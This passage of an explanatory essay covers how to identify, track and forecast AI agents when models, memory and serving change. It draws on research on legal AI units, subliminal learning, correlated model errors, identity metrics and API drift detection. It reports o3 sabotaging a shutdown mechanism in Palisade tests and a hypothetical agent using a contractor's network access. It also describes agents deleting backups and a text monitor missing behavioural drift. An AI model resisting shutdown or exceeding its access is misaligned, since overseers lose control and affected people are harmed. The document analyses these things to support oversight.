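A forecaster should treat a change of model in the middle of a conversation as a partial break. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy before the change. The new model can still read that message, so we can still expect it to avoid recipes with nuts. But if the old model tended to agree with everything the user said, the new one may not.

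Other philosophers draw the boundary elsewhere. Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting conversation partner is an illusion, because only a written transcript connects one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also carries forward information from its earlier processing. They calculate that when Llama 3 70B predicts the token after the 101st, it draws on 64,000 separate connections to earlier positions. They favour the virtual instance over the thread because a new model wouldn't inherit those connections. But in principle, a forecaster who knows the weights and the transcript would learn nothing more from these connections, or from any other activations.

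Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, place the character in the conversation, which the user and one or more models sustain together. Their main reason is that attributing beliefs and desires to the character makes the dialogue much easier to predict. An experimenter could test this by switching models partway through many conversations. If forecasts based on the character stayed accurate, the character would be a better unit for prediction than any one model.

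### The unit that the law needs

Courts have a different use for a boundary, which is to identify the AI that made a decision. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a Claude agent that someone asks to speed up a home internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself and works with a GPT service and several small Qwen models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. By then the Qwen models no longer exist, and nobody can establish which AI decided to use the access point.

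Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which links each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals so that the law can penalise the AI itself. They think the law needs both, because an owner often can't foresee or monitor what an agent does.

The paper explains the second task with twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is satisfied as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the punishment while Betty carries on, so the law has to treat them as one. Whether deterrence requires treating the twins as one agent or two therefore depends on how their goals are connected.

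It is hard to tell whether copies of a model have connected goals. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. The model resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend concern to their copies. They may be right, but small changes in wording often alter a model's behaviour for other reasons.

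Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued, and its actions would count legally only if they carried its digital certificate. The AIs would need the company's money and computing power to achieve their goals, so they would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. Companies whose AIs chose badly would tend to run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to act like coherent agents, although they accept that the AI managers will make mistakes.

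A good legal unit may be a poor unit for forecasting. Suppose an A-corp uses Claude, GPT and Qwen agents, and a flaw in Qwen's weights causes an accident. The A-corp pays, but we learn more from the accident about Qwen agents in other companies than about the Claude agents in this one. If the A-corp then replaces all its models, it still owes the money, but its past conduct becomes much less useful for predicting what it will do next. A legal unit also needs something to lose, which doesn't matter for forecasting.

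### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The best-known evidence that shared origin matters comes from Alex Cloud and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that models can pick up traits from seemingly unrelated data, a process they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. A "teacher" model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" on the rest. The student came to prefer owls, although it never saw the instruction. Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer when teacher and student had different base models.

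Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with a small Qwen model and several other animals. They trained each student on 10,000 number sequences, then asked it 50 questions 100 times each. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers when training and testing both used Qwen's default system prompt. When the test used an empty system prompt, the same students mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of answers. A trait can therefore be strong in one context and hardly show in another, even though the weights are identical.

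Blank and colleagues propose that the instruction shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, much like a persona vector, and that the student acquires a similar shift by learning to imitate the teacher's numbers. The direction's effect on numbers is partly specific to the model. When they applied the shifts found in another model, OLMo, to OLMo itself, it became worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

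Skills can pass between models too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen teacher that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy answered 11,000 unrelated requests. Training on those answers improved letter counting in a student that started as the same Qwen model, though the student remained far below the teacher. A control student stayed at 26.6%. A student based on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

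Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that transfer between different base models is usually weak but not impossible. They used versions of Pythia, a small language model, that differed in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. For each pairing, they counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more than any control student did:

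| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The last column leaves out the less successful students, so it overstates the typical gain, especially in the lower rows. The gap was smaller for versions of OLMo, where the median gain was 9.6 points within one model and 2.1 to 3.4 points across different models.

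Sharing the teacher's model gave students no consistent advantage when they learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from text it had written. These probabilities can reveal the trait more directly, because a bear-loving teacher may assign "bear" a higher probability even in text that never mentions bears. Removing animal names from the training signal greatly reduced the transfer.

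Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than the other. With this second method, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. No rule about whether two models are "the same" can capture this difference, because if one model is the same as another, the reverse must also be true.

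Researchers still disagree about when the effect occurs. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights, so an adapter doesn't seem to be necessary.

### Different models, same mistakes

Models with different origins can still behave alike. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. They compared each pair of models only on questions both got wrong, because accurate models often agree just by being right.

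| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On HuggingFace, models from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same architecture agreed 7.6 points more often. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. More capable models therefore seem to make more similar mistakes, whichever company builds them.

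Other tests also find that models from different companies make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

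Some of this agreement probably arises because some questions have an especially tempting wrong answer. A forecaster who already knew which answer was tempting would learn less from seeing another model's mistake. Whatever the cause, a checker model from a different company gives less protection than it would if the two models' errors were independent.

Shared origin is therefore a good predictor of whether a trait can pass from one model's writing into another model's weights. It is a weaker predictor of whether two models will make the same mistake, because unrelated models often share mistakes too. It doesn't predict whether a trait will appear in a particular context, as the wolf experiment shows.

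### One fault among 1,000 instances

Suppose a company plans to run 1,000 instances of the same coding agent, each on its own project. They all have the same weights, and each group of 50 shares a memory store. One instance runs a day early and deletes its project's backups. Suppose also that this fault occurs in 30% of runs when its cause is present and never otherwise. The forecast for the other 999 depends on where the cause lies:

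| Cause | Other instances exposed | Expected faults |
|---|---|---|
| A message in that one context | 0 | 0 |
| A note in the shared memory store | 49 | About 15 |
| The weights, in any context | 999 | About 300 |
| The weights, but only in the tenth of projects that contain a trigger | About 100 | About 30 |

If the company doesn't know the cause, it can use the fault to estimate how likely each possible cause is. Suppose it chose the early instance at random and thought three causes equally likely: one bad context among the 1,000, one bad memory store, or bad weights that affect every instance. The chance that the early instance was exposed is 0.1% in the first case, 5% in the second and 100% in the third. After seeing the fault, the company should put the probability of bad weights at 1 / (1 + 0.05 + 0.001), or about 95%. That probability would be lower if the company knew that bad contexts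 were far more common than bad weights.

The conclusion changes if all 1,000 instances have run and only one deleted its backups. Bad weights would have caused about 300 faults and a bad memory store about 15, so a problem in one context, or a very rare trigger, is now much more likely. The company needs to know how many instances ran without a fault as well as how many had one.

It can also run experiments. If a fresh instance with no memory file deletes backups on an ordinary project, the weights are enough to cause the fault. If the fault appears only when the instance can read the shared store, the store is involved. Each test needs repeating, because even with the cause present, ten runs in a row would show no fault about 3% of the time.

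A fault that starts in one context may spread beyond it. In Cloud and colleagues' experiment, the teacher's love of owls came only from an instruction in its context, but training the student on the teacher's output put the preference into the student's weights. If the company trains the next version of its agent on records from the faulty instance, removing every mention of backups may not keep the fault out. Researchers have shown this transfer for animal preferences and letter counting, but it is less certain for a habit like deleting files. The risk is probably greatest if the new version starts from the same base model.

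## Tracking an agent that keeps changing

A month-long record of an agent's behaviour shows what it did with the weights, notes and software it had then. The record is a good guide to the next month only if those parts last or their replacements work in the same way. Learning changes the agent's policy, so records of an agent that learns quickly also go out of date quickly.

### Agents that never settle

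Many learning programs eventually stop changing, and their later behaviour is then a good guide to what they will do. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* describes the ones that don't. It starts with a basis, Λ_B, which is a set of fixed ways of behaving, such as every policy that one neural network could carry out with different weights. A learning rule picks a member of the basis after each history:

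σ : H → Λ_B

The agent then acts as that member of the basis would. If there is some possible history after which the agent behaves like a single member forever, it has stopped searching. A continual learning agent has no such history and keeps switching between members.

The paper illustrates this with a maze that has ten versions, each with its own walls and rewards. At every step there is a 0.1% chance that the maze switches to another version, with no signal to the learner. One learner always corrected its estimates by the same fraction of the error, while another made smaller and smaller corrections until it stopped learning. Over 250 runs, the one that kept learning earned more reward on average. Its behaviour is also harder to forecast from old records, because it keeps adjusting as the maze changes.

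Whether an agent counts as a continual learner depends on the basis. If each member of the basis is a rule that our coding agent could follow with one fixed memory file, an agent that keeps rewriting the file in ways that alter its behaviour never settles on one rule. But if the members are functions from complete histories to actions, the agent is itself a member, so it is settled from the start. The paper argues that practical limits usually suggest a sensible basis. It also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an agent will ever settle, so a forecaster has to keep checking.

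### The ship of Theseus

Plutarch wrote that the Athenians preserved the ship of Theseus by replacing its planks as they rotted, and that philosophers disagreed about whether it was still the same ship. Thomas Hobbes later imagined someone collecting the old planks and building another ship from them, so that the original parts and the unbroken history belong to different ships.

For a software agent, we can ask whether its parts, its information or its behaviour continue. The answers often differ:

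| Event | Parts | Information | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scaffold crashes and a new copy resumes from the log | New process | Same | Same, if the log is complete |
| Someone removes the disk-space note | Almost all the same | Almost all the same | Deletions fall from 30% to 2% |
| The developer replaces the model but keeps the notes | New weights | Notes survive | Unknown until someone tests it |
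| The provider moves the model to different chips | New hardware | Same | Nearly the same, apart from rounding |

A forecaster wants to predict behaviour, but tests cover only some situations, so two versions of an agent can agree on every test and still differ in the next project. Matching parts give a broader guarantee, because identical weights, context and software produce the same probabilities even in untested situations. When parts change, though, the number of changed parts is a poor measure of the effect, as the one-line note shows. Continuity of information, which Doubrovinski's lineages formalise, helps to identify what has carried over, but not how much it matters to the next action.

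### Five layers, only some of them visible

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, divides a long-running agent into five layers that change at different speeds: pre-training, post-training, self-narrative (files that describe the agent's role and character), memory, and any further training of the weights during use. The model of how they change has four equations:

xₜ = (zₜ⁽¹⁾, zₜ⁽²⁾, zₜ⁽³⁾, zₜ⁽⁴⁾, zₜ⁽⁵⁾)

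aₜ ~ πₜ(· | uₜ, xₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = M(xₜ, uₜ, eₜ, aₜ)

yₜ = O(xₜ)

The full state x consists of the states of the five layers. The agent chooses an action a using the task u and its state, and M then updates the state using the task, the action and feedback e from the surroundings. Overseers see only y, a projection of the state. Tallam defines the total drift between two times, and the drift that overseers can observe, as

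D(t₀, t₁) = Σ α_ℓ d_ℓ(z⁽ℓ⁾ at t₀, z⁽ℓ⁾ at t₁)

D_obs(t₀, t₁) = d_O(O(x at t₀), O(x at t₁))

where each d is a measure of distance and α_ℓ is the importance of layer ℓ to safety. If overseers check only the self-description and someone restores its original text, D_obs is zero however much the memory has changed.

Overseers can read and compare versions of a self-description. They can also read stored memories, but reading a note doesn't tell them how strongly it will affect a decision. Changes to the weights are visible almost only through behaviour. Tallam scores how hard each layer is to govern:

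g = μ c (1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

Here μ is how fast the layer changes, c is how much it affects behaviour, r is how easily someone can reverse a change, and o is how visible it is. With Tallam's illustrative values, which come from judgment rather than measurement, self-narrative scores 0.02, memory 0.61 and weight changes during use 0.90.

If a forecaster has the agent's current weights, knowing how they were trained adds nothing to the prediction, so the forecaster can treat pre-training, post-training and later weight updates as one part. But the forecaster also has to add the scaffold and tools, which aren't among the five layers.

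Tallam tested whether restoring a self-description also restores behaviour. GPT-4.1 mini began with a description that told it to be careful, which Tallam replaced with one that told it to be decisive. While the new description was in place, simulated users kept asking for speed and confidence, and the agent could store these requests. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memory. Another model scored the answers to five tasks, such as whether to release a barely tested fix, on scales from 1 to 7:

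| Condition | Decisive style | Fit with the current description |
|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The share of the change that survived was (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68. This is good evidence that restoring the visible file may not restore behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the edited description had a lasting effect, because the memory also contained users' requests for speed. An agent that had kept the careful description throughout might have stored the same requests and answered the same way, and Tallam didn't test such an agent.

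### Measuring persistence

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, argue that language-model agents have less stable identities than older kinds of agent because the underlying models are stateless, random and sensitive to wording. Perrier and Bennett define an agent's identity as the set of attributes that stay within a tolerance ε throughout a chosen period T:

I = {aᵢ : d(aᵢ at t, aᵢ at t′) ≤ ε for all t, t′ in T}

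An attribute can therefore belong to an agent's identity over a day but not over a month. They propose five measures:

- **Identifiability** is the share of fresh starts from one prompt in which the agent's description of itself matches the expected one.
- **Continuity** is the share of questions about earlier parts of a session that the agent answers correctly, such as which ID number it received.
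- **Consistency** is how often its answers agree when someone rewords the question.
- **Persistence** is how similar its stated identity and goals are from one session to the next.
- **Recovery** is how far corrections bring it back after a disturbance.

If F₁, F₂ and so on are the agent's statements of its identity and goals in successive sessions, the persistence score is the average over t of

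max(0, 1 − d(Fₜ, Fₜ₊₁) / (largest distance between any two sessions + ε))

where ε is now a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Recovery after k corrections is

R_k = max(0, 1 − d(corrected state, original state) / (d(disturbed state, original state) + ε))

If we use the decisive-style score as the distance, restoring the self-description in Tallam's experiment gives a recovery of 1 − 0.68 = 0.32.

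Perrier and Bennett ran five experiments on agents built with GPT-4o mini, and every score was 0 or 1. Identifiability was 0 in all five, because the agent's statements of its name and role never matched the expected ones closely enough. Consistency was 1 in four experiments, continuity and persistence in three each, and recovery in one. Perrier and Bennett suggest that a looser standard might have given a better identifiability score.

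The scores predicted poorly how well the agents planned. Agents that scored zero on identifiability still planned well when they had tools. Agents with two different memory designs scored perfectly on persistence, but the one that retrieved stored text chose and described its tools less well than the other.

The persistence formula may be part of the problem, because it compares each change with the largest change in the same record. Suppose an agent's statement moves the same distance in the same direction from each session to the next, over 11 sessions. Each step is a tenth of the total change, so the agent scores 0.9 even though it has drifted steadily from where it began. Another agent that alternates between two almost identical statements scores about 0, because each small change is also the largest. A forecaster would do better to measure the distance from a fixed starting point on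 a fixed scale.

### Stating a commitment and having it when acting

An agent may state a rule correctly when someone asks about it but not have the rule in its context when it acts. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, propose two scores that separate these cases. They break an identity into ingredients, such as a role and a safety rule, and log which ingredients are active at each step of the scaffold. They then divide the log into windows of several steps:

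P_weak = share of windows in which every ingredient is active at some step

P_strong = share of windows in which every ingredient is active at the same step

P_strong can't be higher than P_weak, but it can be much lower. Suppose one of the coding agent's rules is to ask before deleting live data, and another is that the archive counts as live data. If the scaffold loads one rule at even-numbered steps and the other at odd-numbered steps, every two-step window contains both, so P_weak is 1. The two rules are never loaded at the same step, so P_strong is 0. The agent could state each rule when asked and still delete an archived file without asking first.

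Even a P_strong of 1 isn't enough to forecast a deletion. A window counts if the rules appear together at any step in it, but that may not be the step at which the agent chooses to delete something, so a forecaster should check the context at the step where it makes that choice. The model may also ignore a rule that is in the context, as the agents in Zhang and colleagues' test ignored a rule with the highest priority. Perrier and Bennett leave measuring these scores in real agents to future work.

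### Is the service still running the same model?

A company that pays to use a model over the internet usually can't inspect its weights. In *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a provider's claim to serve a model covers the model family, version, numerical precision, serving settings and details such as the format of tool calls. Tests on the returned text can show that something has changed, but not which of these it was.

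Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the question as a comparison between two sets of answers. P is the distribution of answers from a trusted copy of the model, or from the same service at an earlier date, and Q is the distribution from the service now. The null hypothesis is that P = Q. Their test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

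Here y and y′ are two answers from P to the same prompt, z and z′ are two from Q, and k is the number of positions where two answers have the same token. The statistic is large when answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do.

Suppose the only possible answers are "yes" and "no". The trusted model answers "yes" 90% of the time and the service does so 60% of the time. Two answers match with probability 0.82 if both come from the trusted model, 0.52 if both come from the service, and 0.58 if one comes from each. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. We can test whether chance could explain such a value by shuffling the answers between the two groups many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large.

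Gao and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 5%. With an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models with reduced precision or watermarked text, but a much lower rate for a switch to 16-bit precision. In summer 2024, they tested 31 commercial services for Llama models at a stricter false-alarm rate of 1% and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

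*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test's power stayed below 20% when a provider reduced the precision of smaller models. Differences in the software that runs a model could also produce false results. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduced a rank-based alternative, but it requires a local copy of the real model, so it works only for models with public weights.

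Later tests are cheaper and more sensitive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x" and ask for a single token, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Their statistic is the average change in these values:

S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

where n is the number of tokens and āᵢ is the average log probability of token i in each set of samples. They compared tests by AUC, the probability that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Their test scored 0.915 at a cost of $0.14 a year for hourly checks. Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.670 and would have cost $146. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes across 189 services. Only 23% of the services they could reach through a large gateway returned the necessary probabilities, however.

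Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only the text. They search for prompts on which two or more tokens nearly tie for first place at temperature zero, since even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. The simplest version of the test raises an alarm if a token appears in one set of samples but not in the other. With k equally likely tokens, n₁ old samples and n₂ new ones, its error rates are

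P(false alarm) ≤ k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

P(missed change) ≤ p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the old and new models' tied tokens that the two models have in common. With two tied tokens and 50 old samples, three new samples give a false-alarm rate of up to 25%, and ten reduce it to 0.2%. In practice, the team combines token frequencies from five prompts, which gave an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. In 23 days they found lasting changes at 8 of 53 services. One provider's public log confirmed that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model twice the size.

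Repeating any such test every day will eventually produce a false alarm. The system in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds up the evidence over successive checks and reports a change only when the total passes a threshold. It then uses the latest sample as the new baseline. In trials with five kinds of change, the system detected four at the next check, including a new model version and a reduction in precision. The fifth, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks to detect.

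If a test raises an alarm, a different method can help identify the model. *Forty Questions* (2026) uses one-word answers to do this, and 92 of the 96 services it tested matched the model they claimed to run.

None of these tests measures what a company most wants to know, such as how often an agent deletes files. A change of chips may trigger an alarm without affecting that rate. The tests also never load the agent's memory file, so they miss changes there, even ones that completely change the agent.

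### Drift within and between sessions

An agent's behaviour can also drift while its weights and settings stay fixed, because its context grows. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured this in long coding sessions, one of which had 1,242 turns. At 12 points in the session, the researchers asked 25 test questions and had a judge score the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully in the usual assistant style). They compared the scores with those from a control in which filler text replaced the real session. In one case, the model chose Python as its favourite in the coding session but said it had no favourite in the control.

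Some models hardly drifted and others drifted a lot, with average gaps ranging from −0.15 to +0.83 points across 23 models. The effect often appeared early rather than building steadily, and it persisted when the scaffold shortened the context, so restarting a session from a summary may not remove it. The model's family didn't predict the gap well, so a forecaster has to test the particular model. The scores measure conversational style, as Lu and colleagues' persona measurements partly do, and a model that states a preference for Python isn't necessarily more likely to delete files.

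Wording can also stay the same while behaviour changes. *SCARCE* (2026) studied groups of coding agents that negotiated with each other over several rounds. Their behaviour drifted visibly, but the phrasing of their private reasoning hardly changed. A monitor that compared only the text would have missed the drift, so counting actions such as deletions is safer.

### A procedure for the coding agent

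The company in the running example can keep a dated record of each run, with the outcome, the length of the session and the state of each part:

| Part | What to record | What to test after a change | What to do with old runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Version, provider and results of a model equality test | Standard projects, with and without the disk-space note | Discount them all until the tests are done |
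| Prompt and scaffold | Full instructions, software version and files loaded | Which rules are in the context just before a deletion, then the standard projects | Discount runs that used the changed part |
| Memory file | A copy at the start of every run | The same project with the old and new files | Keep them, grouped by what the file contained |
| Tools | Versions and the reports they returned | The standard projects, including some with failed tests | Keep runs that didn't depend on the changed tool |

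The number of test runs needed depends on the size of the change that matters. Ten runs without a deletion are good evidence that the agent's deletion rate hasn't risen to 30%, but ruling out a 5% rate with similar confidence takes 59 such runs. An agent whose rate was still 2% would pass that test only about 30% of the time, so the company should estimate the rate from more runs instead of requiring a perfect record.

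Suppose the company has 1,000 old runs without the note, 20 of which had deletions, and the developer then releases new weights. The agent deletes old files in five of 50 new test runs. If its deletion rate were still 2%, only about 0.3% of 50-run tests would have five or more runs with deletions, so the company should set the old runs aside and forecast about 10%. Pooling all the runs would give 25/1,050, or 2.4%, because the old runs far outnumber the new ones.

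If the agent had made only one deletion in the 50 runs, the old records would still be useful. But an agent with a 6% deletion rate would also make at most one deletion in about 19% of such tests, so the company shouldn't yet give the old runs full weight. It could count each one as a tenth of a run, which gives a forecast of (2 + 1) / (100 + 50) = 2% and lets new evidence change that forecast quickly. The company would choose the fraction by judging how similar the two versions are likely to be.

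Old evidence also loses value when nobody has reported a change. The 37 suspected changes in log probabilities amount to 0.86 per service per year. At a steady rate, a service would have a 65% chance of going six months without a change. But the rates differed widely between providers, and many of the changes may not have affected conduct, so the estimate supports repeating the standard projects regularly rather than discarding every run after six months.

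These records would be more useful if other people could find them. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues propose giving identifiers to individual instances of AI systems, with linked information for anyone who deals with them. An identifier for the coding agent could lead to its current versions, test results and any past incidents. The record would need a new entry whenever one of the parts changed, because the name alone wouldn't show the change. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a provider's routine operations can change what a name refers to even when the provider considers the model the same.
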